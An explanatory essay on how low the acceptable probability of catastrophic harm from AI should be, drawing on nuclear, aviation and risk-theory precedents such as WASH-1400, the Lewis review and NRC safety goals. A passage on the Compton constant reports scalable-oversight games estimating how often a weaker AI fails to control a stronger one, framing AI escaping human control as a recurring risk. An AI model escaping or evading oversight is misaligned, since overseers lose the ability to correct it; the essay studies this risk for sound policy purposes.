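Their last reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Ammann makes the same point. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing, because testing assumes that the future will resemble the tests. Writing an assumption down also lets other people challenge it. But it doesn't make the assumption more probable, and there is little evidence to collect for some assumptions. Meteorologists can look up how often gusts exceed a limit, but nobody has a comparable record for predicting what attackers will try next year.

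## How low the probability should be when the harm is catastrophic

Even if everyone trusted the world model and the arithmetic, a regulator would still have to decide what probability is low enough. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that someone will accept, per stated unit of exposure. For harms that could kill everyone, proposals range from 1 in 10²² per year to well over 50%. Their proponents disagree mostly about what to count, such as future generations or the benefits of going ahead.

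### Where a limit can come from

Most regulators appear to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), but someone had to choose the original numbers.

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour by comparing the death rates of activities such as driving and hunting with their estimated benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose them than when others impose them, and that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, similar to the routine risks of living. His design target was 1 per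 100 million, a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues objected in 1978 that people may put up with a risk because they know little about it or have no alternative. The people they surveyed wanted most activities to be safer than they were. A defender of Starr can fairly reply, in the case of cars, that people can wish for safety without giving anything up, while driving to work shows what they will actually trade for it. But no one could infer an acceptable risk of extinction from how people behave.

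The nearest substitute is a natural risk that everyone already faces. The physicist Adrian Kent discusses an "asteroid test" in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe us out, so on this test an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion per year. Kent finds the test unconvincing. The far larger number of deaths from natural causes would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent. Supporters can reply that a risk well below the natural one barely changes humanity's prospects, but that doesn't explain why anyone may impose the risk.

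Limits on an individual's risk of death don't transfer to extinction either. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) cites US agencies that accept lifetime risks of death between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for the people most exposed to a hazard. An extinction risk of 1 in a million per lifetime would satisfy such a limit for every person on Earth, yet it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

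Many regulators therefore use societal risk curves, which lower the permitted frequency of an accident as the number of deaths rises. Koessler and colleagues give a Dutch nuclear example, in which the limit for 10 × N deaths is 10⁻⁵/N² per year. That allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. Multiplying the deaths by 100 divides the permitted frequency by 10,000, so the rule is much stricter about large accidents than a limit on expected deaths would be.

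The statisticians Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander criticised such curves in 1997 because they can lead to incoherent decisions. Suppose one plant has a 2 in a billion chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another has a 9 in a million chance per year of one that kills 10. Under the Dutch curve, the first plant is unacceptable and the second is acceptable, although the second has 45 times as many expected deaths. The reply is that 1,000 deaths at once can do more damage than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each, because they can overwhelm hospitals or end a town. This reply is strongest for extinction, which would leave nobody to repair the damage, but it doesn't determine how steep the curve should be. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the Dutch formula gives a limit of about 1 in 10²³ per year, while a curve that starts at the same point but holds expected deaths constant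 gives about 1 in 10¹⁴, though neither curve was designed for this purpose.

A regulator can also require developers to keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British practice, developers must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This standard is very demanding when the harm is extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million expected lives. Even at $1 million per life, that reduction would justify spending $8 trillion.

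Critics call the ALARP principle vague and say it stifles innovation. A worse problem for catastrophic risks is that a developer who knows of no effective safety measure could call a 10% risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The usual remedy is to set a ceiling above which a risk is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce, often with a lower limit below which no further reduction is required. The ceiling then needs its own justification.

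Weighing expected harm against expected benefit can supply a maximum acceptable probability. If a project would save a million lives but might kill all 8 billion people, it saves lives on average as long as the probability of disaster is below 1 in 8,000. Kent applies similar reasoning to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, for which physicists had bounded the probability of disaster at 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years. With 6 billion people alive at the time, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the same expected number of certain deaths. The head of CERN's safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

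A better objection is that the people who bear the risk may not benefit and may never have agreed to the exchange. The benefits can also be as speculative as the harm. Kent admits that the collider might have had a tiny chance of producing a discovery that saved vast numbers of lives. Defenders of the method reply that every threshold implies some exchange of benefits for risk, so it is better to make it openly. Koessler and colleagues note that AI companies already make such judgements implicitly whenever they release a system. Even so, as Kent insists, large benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible.

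### A probability per what

Like a failure rate, a limit needs a unit of exposure. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to about 1% over a century, 9.5% over 1,000 years and 50% after about 6,900 years. The physicists who calculated the bound for the collider overlooked this accumulation when they wrote that their result made it safe to run the machine for 500 million years. At the highest rate the bound allows, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

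For a system that acts often, the limit on the probability of catastrophic harm has to be far lower per action than per year. A system that takes a million actions a day takes 365 million a year.

| Probability of catastrophe per action | Expected catastrophes per year | Probability of at least one in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 365 | Practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 0.365 | 31% |
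| 1 in a trillion | 0.000365 | 1 in 2,700 |

To stay below 1 in 10,000 per year, the system would need a probability of about 1 in 3.7 trillion per action. The last column assumes that actions fail independently, but a shared defect could make the yearly probability much lower. At 1 in a billion per action, the yearly probability is between 1 in a billion and 36.5%, depending on how the failures are related. Without evidence of how they are related, a cautious regulator would use 36.5%, the sum of the probabilities for all the actions.

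Risks also accumulate across developers and kinds of accident. If ten companies are each allowed to impose an independent extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the total is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or 9.5% per century. Koessler and colleagues describe how the US space industry once limited each of three dangers from a rocket launch to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. They also warn that a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

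A limit on added risk needs a fixed baseline as well. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that AI developers compare new models with different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose each of 50 releases adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, and the developer compares each release only with the one before. Every release stays within a limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they add 1 in 200. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers' frameworks often give no method for combining different risks into an overall judgement.

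### Average, percentile or worst case

Suppose the regulator sets a limit of 1 in 100 million per year. The analysts are 99% sure that the rate is 1 in a billion, but they give a 1% chance to a theory under which it is 1 in 10,000. Whether the system passes depends on how the regulator summarizes their beliefs.

| Figure compared with the limit | Value per year | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95th percentile of belief | 1 in a billion | Passes by a factor of 10 |
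| Average | 1 in a million | Fails by a factor of 100 |
| Worst theory | 1 in 10,000 | Fails by a factor of 10,000 |

The average is the predictive probability of a catastrophe in the coming year, and it adds up correctly across systems. If 100 systems each had an independent 1% chance of having the dangerous rate, every one would pass at the 95th percentile, but there would be a 63% chance that at least one had that rate. Adding the averages gives a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year, from which the regulator can see that the set of systems is far from safe.

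The regulator doesn't need an exact probability for the dangerous theory, even though nearly all of the average comes from the 1% assigned to it, which may be little more than a guess. The system passes only if that probability is below about 1 in 11,000, and few analysts could defend so much confidence in a new technology. Ord and colleagues thought that even published scientific arguments have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed.

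A percentile depends less on such guesses and directly shows how sure the analysts are. For familiar machinery, it is also usually a stricter test than the average. If belief about a failure rate forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile is higher than the average unless the average is more than about 220 times the median. Beliefs about catastrophes can easily be spread more widely than that, which makes the percentile the more lenient test. If a system's average is within the limit, its 95th percentile can be at most 20 times the limit. A system that passes at the 95th percentile can still have an average failure probability of about 5%, as with any 95% bound.

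Using a percentile also gives developers an incentive to argue that a frightening theory deserves slightly less than 5% probability, because they can then ignore it however frightening it is. With an average, lowering the theory's probability reduces its contribution only in proportion.

When no distribution of belief is defensible, the regulator may have only an upper bound on the risk. Kent advises asking whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly as high as the bound. He gave this warning after a second group of physicists wrote that their more cautious assumptions still left "a comfortable margin of error", although one of those assumptions gave a bound as high as about 1 in 10,000. They withdrew the remark after he criticised it. Kent accepts that the true risk may well have been zero, but the bound alone did not show that.

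Many people are more cautious when they don't know the odds. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each, and the mix in the other is unknown. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, because red and black would both have to be less likely than 50%. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized it in 1989 with a rule that ranks options by their lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions.

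To a strict Bayesian, ambiguity aversion is an error. Ellsberg replied that some people keep the preference even after careful reflection, and it seems reasonable to give it weight when other people's lives are at stake. But considering only the worst theory is too cautious, and in the slot-machine game it blocked almost everything. A more workable rule is to give the dangerous theory a range of probabilities and use the highest average probability of harm that results. If the analysts can defend anything from 0.1% to 5% for the theory, that average lies between 1 in 10 million and 5 in a million. The system exceeds the limit even at the lower end, so the regulator needn't settle the analysts' dispute.

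Extinction also removes the chance to correct a mistake. If a regulator licenses a drone that is worse than expected, early crashes reveal the problem and the regulator can ground the fleet. After an extinction, nobody is left to learn from the failure, and a clean record beforehand reveals very little. A century without a catastrophe would lower the probability of the theory with a rate of 1 in 10,000 only from 1% to 0.99%, so analysts would need other evidence to rule it out. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and waiting would bring useful information, a positive expected benefit isn't enough to justify going ahead. For extinction, there is a strong case for delaying if research could settle which theory is right, and for using the average, with a cautious weight on the theories that the evidence can't exclude, rather than the 95th percentile,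 which would ignore a theory with a 1% probability.

### Russell's limit and the Compton constant

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that if we accept a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable probability of extinction from AI must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion (interview by Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*).

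Russell's starting figure is open to question. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites a US limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core, from which the same reasoning would give an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Russell's limit for extinction is also surprisingly close to his figure for a meltdown, given how many more people would die. It allows between 8 and 80 expected deaths per year, whereas a meltdown that killed 1,000 people would cause 0.0001 expected deaths per year at the rate he starts from. Kent lowers a British limit for radioactive waste in proportion to the number of deaths and arrives at 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, or 1 in 10²² after allowing for the people who could live over the next billion years. Russell's proposal is lenient by the standards of ordinary safety regulation, even though it looks extreme beside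 current estimates of the danger.

Russell adds that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI researchers commonly put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. These estimates usually have no time unit, while Russell's limits seem to be per year. Spread over a century, 10% is about 1 in 1,000 per year, which is 100,000 to a million times his limits. Without this conversion, the multiple would be 10 million to 100 million. The interview doesn't include the conversion, so he may have reached his figure another way.

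Max Tegmark, one of Engels' co-authors, wants AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. The paper calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Physicists on the project considered whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction that would burn the atmosphere. According to a 1959 interview by the writer Pearl Buck, Compton had decided to stop if the probability of global catastrophe was above a certain figure, and the calculated probability was slightly below it.

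Sources disagree about the figure. Kent, who cites the interview, gives 3 in a million. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give 3 in 100,000. The news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives 1 in 3 million. The highest figure is 90 times the lowest. The number also does not seem to come from any real calculation. In their technical report, the physicists argued that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect, but they gave no probability and no results from which one could be derived. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

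A threshold of 3 in a million would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, and Compton was weighing that risk against the danger of losing a world war. If the figure is read as an estimate instead, it shows how easily people repeat a precise number that has no basis.

Engels and colleagues have begun to measure the constant with games in which a weaker AI system tries to oversee a stronger one. When the stronger system was rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale, they estimated that oversight would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. They describe the games as simplified, so the results are not estimates of the real probability. They also point out that the risk recurs whenever people have to bring a new system under control. With a 1% risk each year, the probability that people are still in control would fall to 50%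 after 69 years.

### From a risk limit to a test of abilities

Estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds indirectly, to set the capability thresholds that companies already use. Capability thresholds are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. A company or regulator would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed that level.

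To see how this might work, suppose the limit is an added probability of 1 in 10,000 per year that terrorists kill many people with a biological weapon. Analysts assume that 20 groups a year would try, and that 1% of those with a workable design would succeed in building and using the weapon. The AI system may then raise a group's chance of getting a workable design by at most

0.0001 / (20 × 0.01) = 0.0005,

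or 0.05 percentage points. The company would have to apply extra safeguards before its system's help became more useful than that. (The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend.)

The result in this example is also sensitive to the number of groups. If there are 200 instead of 20, the permitted increase is ten times smaller. And if nobody could produce a workable design without AI, then by the rule of three, about 6,000 attempts with AI would all have to fail to confirm that the chance of success is below 0.05%. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They also expect companies to have an incentive to produce low estimates, and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

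### Arguments for accepting much higher risks

Some economic and philosophical work supports limits millions of times higher than Russell's. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a world where AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the income it has gained. It should continue as long as

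growth rate / yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life / a year's consumption.

The left side is 10. The right side starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should stop after 40 years, having accepted a 33% risk of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster, with a standard measure of this at 2 instead of 1, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how much people value becoming many times richer.

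Longer lives could justify far more risk, because a person's hundredth extra year may be worth nearly as much as the first. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without superintelligence. If it could keep death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, people might live about 1,400 years. For someone with 40 years left, launching it immediately would then increase expected lifespan if the probability that it kills them is below 97%.

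That figure compares launching now with never launching, so the calculation changes if waiting makes the technology safer. Just under 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so the people now alive lose a little under 0.8% of the possible gain for each year of delay. If the risk is currently 20%, a delay is worthwhile for them when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points per year. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

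Bostrom's analysis counts only people who already exist. If we also count future generations, and humanity could last another billion years, a year's delay would lose roughly a billionth of the future. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in a billion. This threshold differs from Bostrom's by a factor of six million, although both use expected values and could start from the same estimate of the danger. Kent concedes that it is difficult to say who would suffer the loss if future people never existed, and he doesn't know which view most people hold.

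These are disagreements about values, which experts in probability have no special authority to settle. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Starr's view that the technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have also taken over deciding how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set thresholds, partly because companies don't bear most of the harm. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

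## How nuclear and aviation regulators have used probabilities of failure

Regulators have set acceptable probabilities of failure for reactors and airliners for decades. They have also had to decide how far to trust engineers' calculations that a design meets them. The regulator that published the first thorough calculation for nuclear power withdrew its support just over three years later.

### A meltdown once in 20,000 years

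In the early 1970s, nobody could estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown by counting meltdowns, because commercial reactors of the usual types in the United States had run for only about 200 reactor-years in total and none had melted. By the rule of three, that record gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 67 per reactor-year on the probability of a meltdown, which is too high to be reassuring.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, calculated a reactor's probability of failure from the behaviour of its parts. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the study, which took about 60 people three years. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the government safety adviser Stephen Hanauer had asked beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

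The team used event trees, which follow an initial fault forward through the success or failure of each safety system, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to its components and operators. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and two emergency pumps each fail once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the core loses its cooling once in 10 million years. If they also share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the figure is about once in 900,000 years, and nearly all of it comes from the power supply. (These numbers are invented.)

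The team added up the probabilities of all the accident paths they had found and got a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors expected by 1980, that meant an average of one meltdown every 200 years. They put the uncertainty at a factor of 5 in either direction. They calculated that most meltdowns would kill nobody and that a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that did.

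The calculated rate was 300 times lower than the bound from experience, so nearly all the reassurance came from the trees. The team conceded they could not prove they had considered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely they had missed an important one.

### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method of event and fault trees. The group could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but it was certain that the range around the estimate was too narrow.

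They had several reasons. Some of the study's probability distributions came from only a few data points. The team had analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, many of which lacked an automatic pump shutdown that made one kind of meltdown ten times less likely. Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded.

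Lewis and colleagues most harshly criticised how the team estimated failures with a shared cause. Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction when they slide into the core, and a single rod fails to slide in about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, three neighbouring rods all fail once in 10¹² attempts. If one rod failure in 100 affects all three, they fail together once in a million attempts. The team multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two probabilities is 1 in 2 million, 500 times the team's figure.

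Lewis and colleagues did not object to calculating a predictive probability by averaging over models, weighted by how strongly experts believe each one. But the square root gives the median of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, not that average. If the two models marked the 5th and 95th percentiles of such a curve, its average would be about 7 in a million, which is higher than the pessimistic model's estimate.

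The same arithmetic applies to the whole study, which reported medians that some readers took for averages. If the uncertainty is a factor of 5, a median of 1 in 20,000 corresponds to an average of about 1 in 12,000, and if it is a factor of 30, the average is about 1 in 2,400. A team that understates its uncertainty can therefore understate the risk, even when its median is right.

The review defended the use of expert opinion, arguing that the study could not have produced any figures without it and that experienced people can judge odds well, as betting on horse races shows. Lewis and colleagues worried more about events that nobody had experienced, such as the steel vessel around the core bursting. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever make people highly confident that the meltdown rate was far below the limit set by experience.

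The industry's reply largely agreed with the review that the study's error range was too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error range was too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper that compared the study's predictions with operating experience, cites an industry report that found the range perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

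In January 1979, the NRC said in a policy statement that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) told the NRC's staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. The staff could still use the probabilities to compare one design or requirement with another, provided they considered the review's criticisms.

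Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. If American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied a 2.5% chance of at least one meltdown, so the accident was weak evidence against that rate. It combined a routine disturbance, a small loss of coolant through a stuck valve, and mistakes by the operators. The study had listed all three as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The study had therefore been more useful for ranking dangers than for estimating the total risk. After the accident, two official inquiries urged the NRC to use such analyses more.

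### One-thousandth of everyday risk

The NRC still needed a standard to compare the results with. In its 1986 Safety Goals policy, it limited the risk from a nuclear plant to 0.1% of the risks people already faced. Each year at that time, an American had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident and about a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer. The goals were therefore yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for sudden death in a reactor accident, averaged over people within a mile of the plant, and 2 in a million for fatal cancer among people within ten miles.

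In the policy, the NRC also chose to compare its goals with the average over the analysts' uncertainty, because averages were customary in weighing costs and benefits. An average gives weight to theories that predict a high risk, which a percentile can leave out. The NRC added that using averages did not remove the need to understand the uncertainties, many of which came from a lack of experience with severe accidents.

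Calculating deaths requires a model of the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation, so the NRC's staff usually work with two simpler quantities. The core damage frequency is how often a reactor's fuel would overheat enough to be severely damaged. The large early release frequency is how often a lot of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could leave. The usual limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

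These limits follow from the health goals with some pessimistic assumptions. NRC staff assumed that a large early release gives a person nearby a 3% chance of sudden death:

1 in 100,000 × 3% = 3 in 10 million per year, against a goal of 5 in 10 million.

For cancer, they assumed that the building around the reactor fails to hold anything back, and that core damage then gives a person in the area a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer:

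1 in 10,000 × 0.4% = 4 in 10 million per year, against a goal of 2 in a million.

If 100 reactors were all at the limit for core damage, there would be one such accident per century on average. That may be more often than the public expects from reactors that meet their safety goals. The goals also cover only deaths. The 2011 Fukushima accident caused no immediate deaths from radiation, but about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The 1986 policy also included a guideline that any large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff could not find a definition of "large" that fitted the health goals, and dropped the guideline in 1993.

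### Why the NRC calls its decisions risk-informed

A plant owner may ask the NRC for permission to test a pump less often or keep it out of service for longer. Under the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also called Regulatory Guide 1.174, the change should meet five conditions. It must comply with existing regulations, unless the owner requests an exemption. It must preserve defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all rely on the same thing, and leave sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the results.

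The NRC defines "small" numerically. It normally considers an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year, unless the plant's total seems to be well above 1 in 10,000 per year. For an increase of up to 1 in 100,000, the owner has to show that the total is below 1 in 10,000. The NRC does not normally accept larger increases. The figures for large early releases are each ten times lower. Reviewers also look at the combined effect of earlier changes, so an owner can't easily add a large risk in small steps.

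The NRC could in theory have allowed owners to remove every measure that costs more than its calculated benefit. It chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. In a 1999 paper, it defined a "risk-based" decision as one that relies solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, and said it did not endorse this approach.

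The difference between risk-based and risk-informed regulation matters when a calculation makes a safety system look useless. Suppose a spare pump reduces the calculated core damage frequency by only 1 in 100 million per year. A risk-based regulator would let the owner scrap it. But the calculation includes only accidents that somebody thought of, and the pump may also help in others. A risk-informed regulator would still require the owner to show that enough layers of protection remain without the pump. This requirement limits the harm if the analysis is flawed, and nobody has to estimate how likely a flaw is.

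Nobody can say exactly how much safety the extra layers provide, so a plant owner can fairly complain that an unquantified benefit can be used to justify almost any expense. The NRC accepts some of this complaint. Its policy since 1995 has been to use risk assessments partly to remove unnecessary requirements.

NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty, treats a risk assessment as a model of random events and concentrates on what analysts don't know about the model itself. They may be unsure what a component's failure rate is, how to represent a physical process, or whether the list of accidents is complete. The detailed advice is about estimates of core damage and large early releases.

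Uncertainty about a failure rate affects every part of the same type at once. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a type of valve fails once in 1,000 attempts, and think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. If they square the average rate to estimate the probability that two valves both fail, their answer will be about a third of the correct value.

American nuclear regulation follows Kaplan and Garrick's "probability of frequency", in which analysts assign probabilities to the possible frequencies of an accident. The NRC compares the probability-weighted average of those frequencies with its goals. A figure of 1 in 100,000 per year for core damage is the frequency a well-informed team should expect, and no plant has run long enough to confirm it.

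### Changes to American nuclear rules in 2026

Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for nuclear reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026. The NRC describes it as based on risk and performance and open to any reactor technology. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), applicants can choose between Part 53 and the older, more prescriptive rules.

Core damage frequency makes little sense for some new designs, such as reactors whose fuel is already liquid. An earlier draft of Part 53 therefore required a comprehensive measure of a plant's risk. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called this requirement a departure from the NRC's earlier use of such measures. The safety goals in the 1986 policy are aims, not legal requirements, so making a calculated risk a condition of the licence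 would have given the number a larger role. After comments that the drafts were too rigid, the NRC changed its proposal on health objectives and expanded the text on other ways to assess risk, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.

The NRC is also revising its older rules. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports that the draft puts more emphasis on flexible, risk-informed options. The NRC has reissued a trial guide for judging whether risk assessments of reactors not cooled by ordinary water are good enough to rely on. It wants to try the guide on real applications before settling the remaining technical questions. These reactors have the least operating experience, so their calculated risks depend most on the quality of the assessment.

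The NRC is also reconsidering its use of the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at the smallest doses. A model that predicts fewer cancers from low doses would lower the calculated risk of every plant, making the cancer goal easier to meet without any change to the reactors.

### Britain's two lines

Britain published its own limits on tolerable risk in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The inquiry's inspector, Frank Layfield, had recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the government's safety agency, explain what risk it considered tolerable. The agency set the upper limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from any large industrial plant, which was roughly the risk of dying on the roads. It considered a risk below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable.

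When the risk is between these two figures, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now oversees British reactors, uses the same figures for the risk that an accident kills someone off the site. It calls the higher figure a basic safety level and the lower one a basic safety objective. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year.

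An American plant owner can show that the plant meets a set goal. A British operator whose plant is at 1 in 100,000 per year, well within the upper limit, must still look for practicable improvements and make them. This legal duty continues even below the lower line, although inspectors will not normally press for more improvements there. The British regulator therefore uses the number to decide how closely to examine a plant, but the number alone doesn't establish that the plant is safe enough.

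British operators must also show that the plant's protection would cope with any fault that could start an accident and is expected more than about once in 100,000 years. They have to make pessimistic assumptions about the equipment, and they must pass this test even if the plant's overall risk is low. The test relies much less on probability, but probability still determines which faults it covers, so an operator who underestimates how often a fault occurs could leave that fault out.

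### A limit on claims about software

Sizewell B was also the first British reactor to rely on software for its main protection system, the one with about 100,000 lines of code that Littlewood and Rushby describe. The system was originally meant to fail at most once in 10,000 emergencies. Assessors were not convinced that anyone could justify this figure for so much code, and the figure in the final safety case was 1 in 1,000.

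The 1 in 1,000 figure was a limit on what the operator could claim from the evidence, and the software had not become worse when the figure changed. By the rule of three, 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure support a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and 30,000, which computers can run, would support 1 in 10,000. Showing that the simulated emergencies are a fair sample of real ones is harder, and more runs cannot make up for an unrepresentative sample.

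The assessors therefore wanted more than a test record. The developers had to show that they had followed the best available practice, and independent teams had to examine the finished program, partly with mathematical tools. Neither kind of evidence yields a probability, so experts had to judge whether all the evidence together supported a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

If the reliability claim for one safety system is weaker, another system has to be more reliable. Suppose an emergency that requires a shutdown happens once a year, and the reactor may fail to shut down at most once in 10 million years. Suppose also that the software and its backup fail independently. If the software is claimed to fail at most once in 10,000 emergencies, the backup may fail once in 1,000. If the claim for the software is only once in 1,000, the backup may fail only once in 10,000. The weaker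 claim was acceptable for Sizewell B because the plant had a simple backup without software.

Similar limits now apply more widely. The international standard IEC 61226 suggests about 1 in 10,000 as the lowest probability of failure to claim for any single system that contains software. British inspectors generally do not accept a claim below 1 in 100,000 for a group of similar components, however large, because a shared fault could disable them all. They describe this limit as a judgement about what current data and methods can support.

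Such figures are degrees of belief, with a limit on how small a probability of failure can be claimed. They can be far from the true failure rate, which is zero for the software at Sizewell B if it has no faults. An engineer who averages over all the evidence might arrive at 1 in a million for a simple program but have to write 1 in 100,000. But as Ord and colleagues' formula implies, the chance that the argument for a very small figure is wrong usually outweighs the figure itself. The limit is a crude way to allow for that chance, and it means engineers gain nothing by arguing for even smaller figures.

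### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft regulators could start from a record of real accidents. According to the official guidance for large aircraft, operational and aircraft-related causes historically led to about one serious accident per million flight hours. About 10% of these accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or about one per 10 million flight hours. Under the guidance, new designs should have a rate no higher than that.

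A manufacturer could check this total only after analysing every system on the aircraft together. To give each team of engineers a target of its own, the regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the total equally:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. An aircraft with 1,000 such possible failures, each exactly at the limit, would have ten times the intended accident rate.

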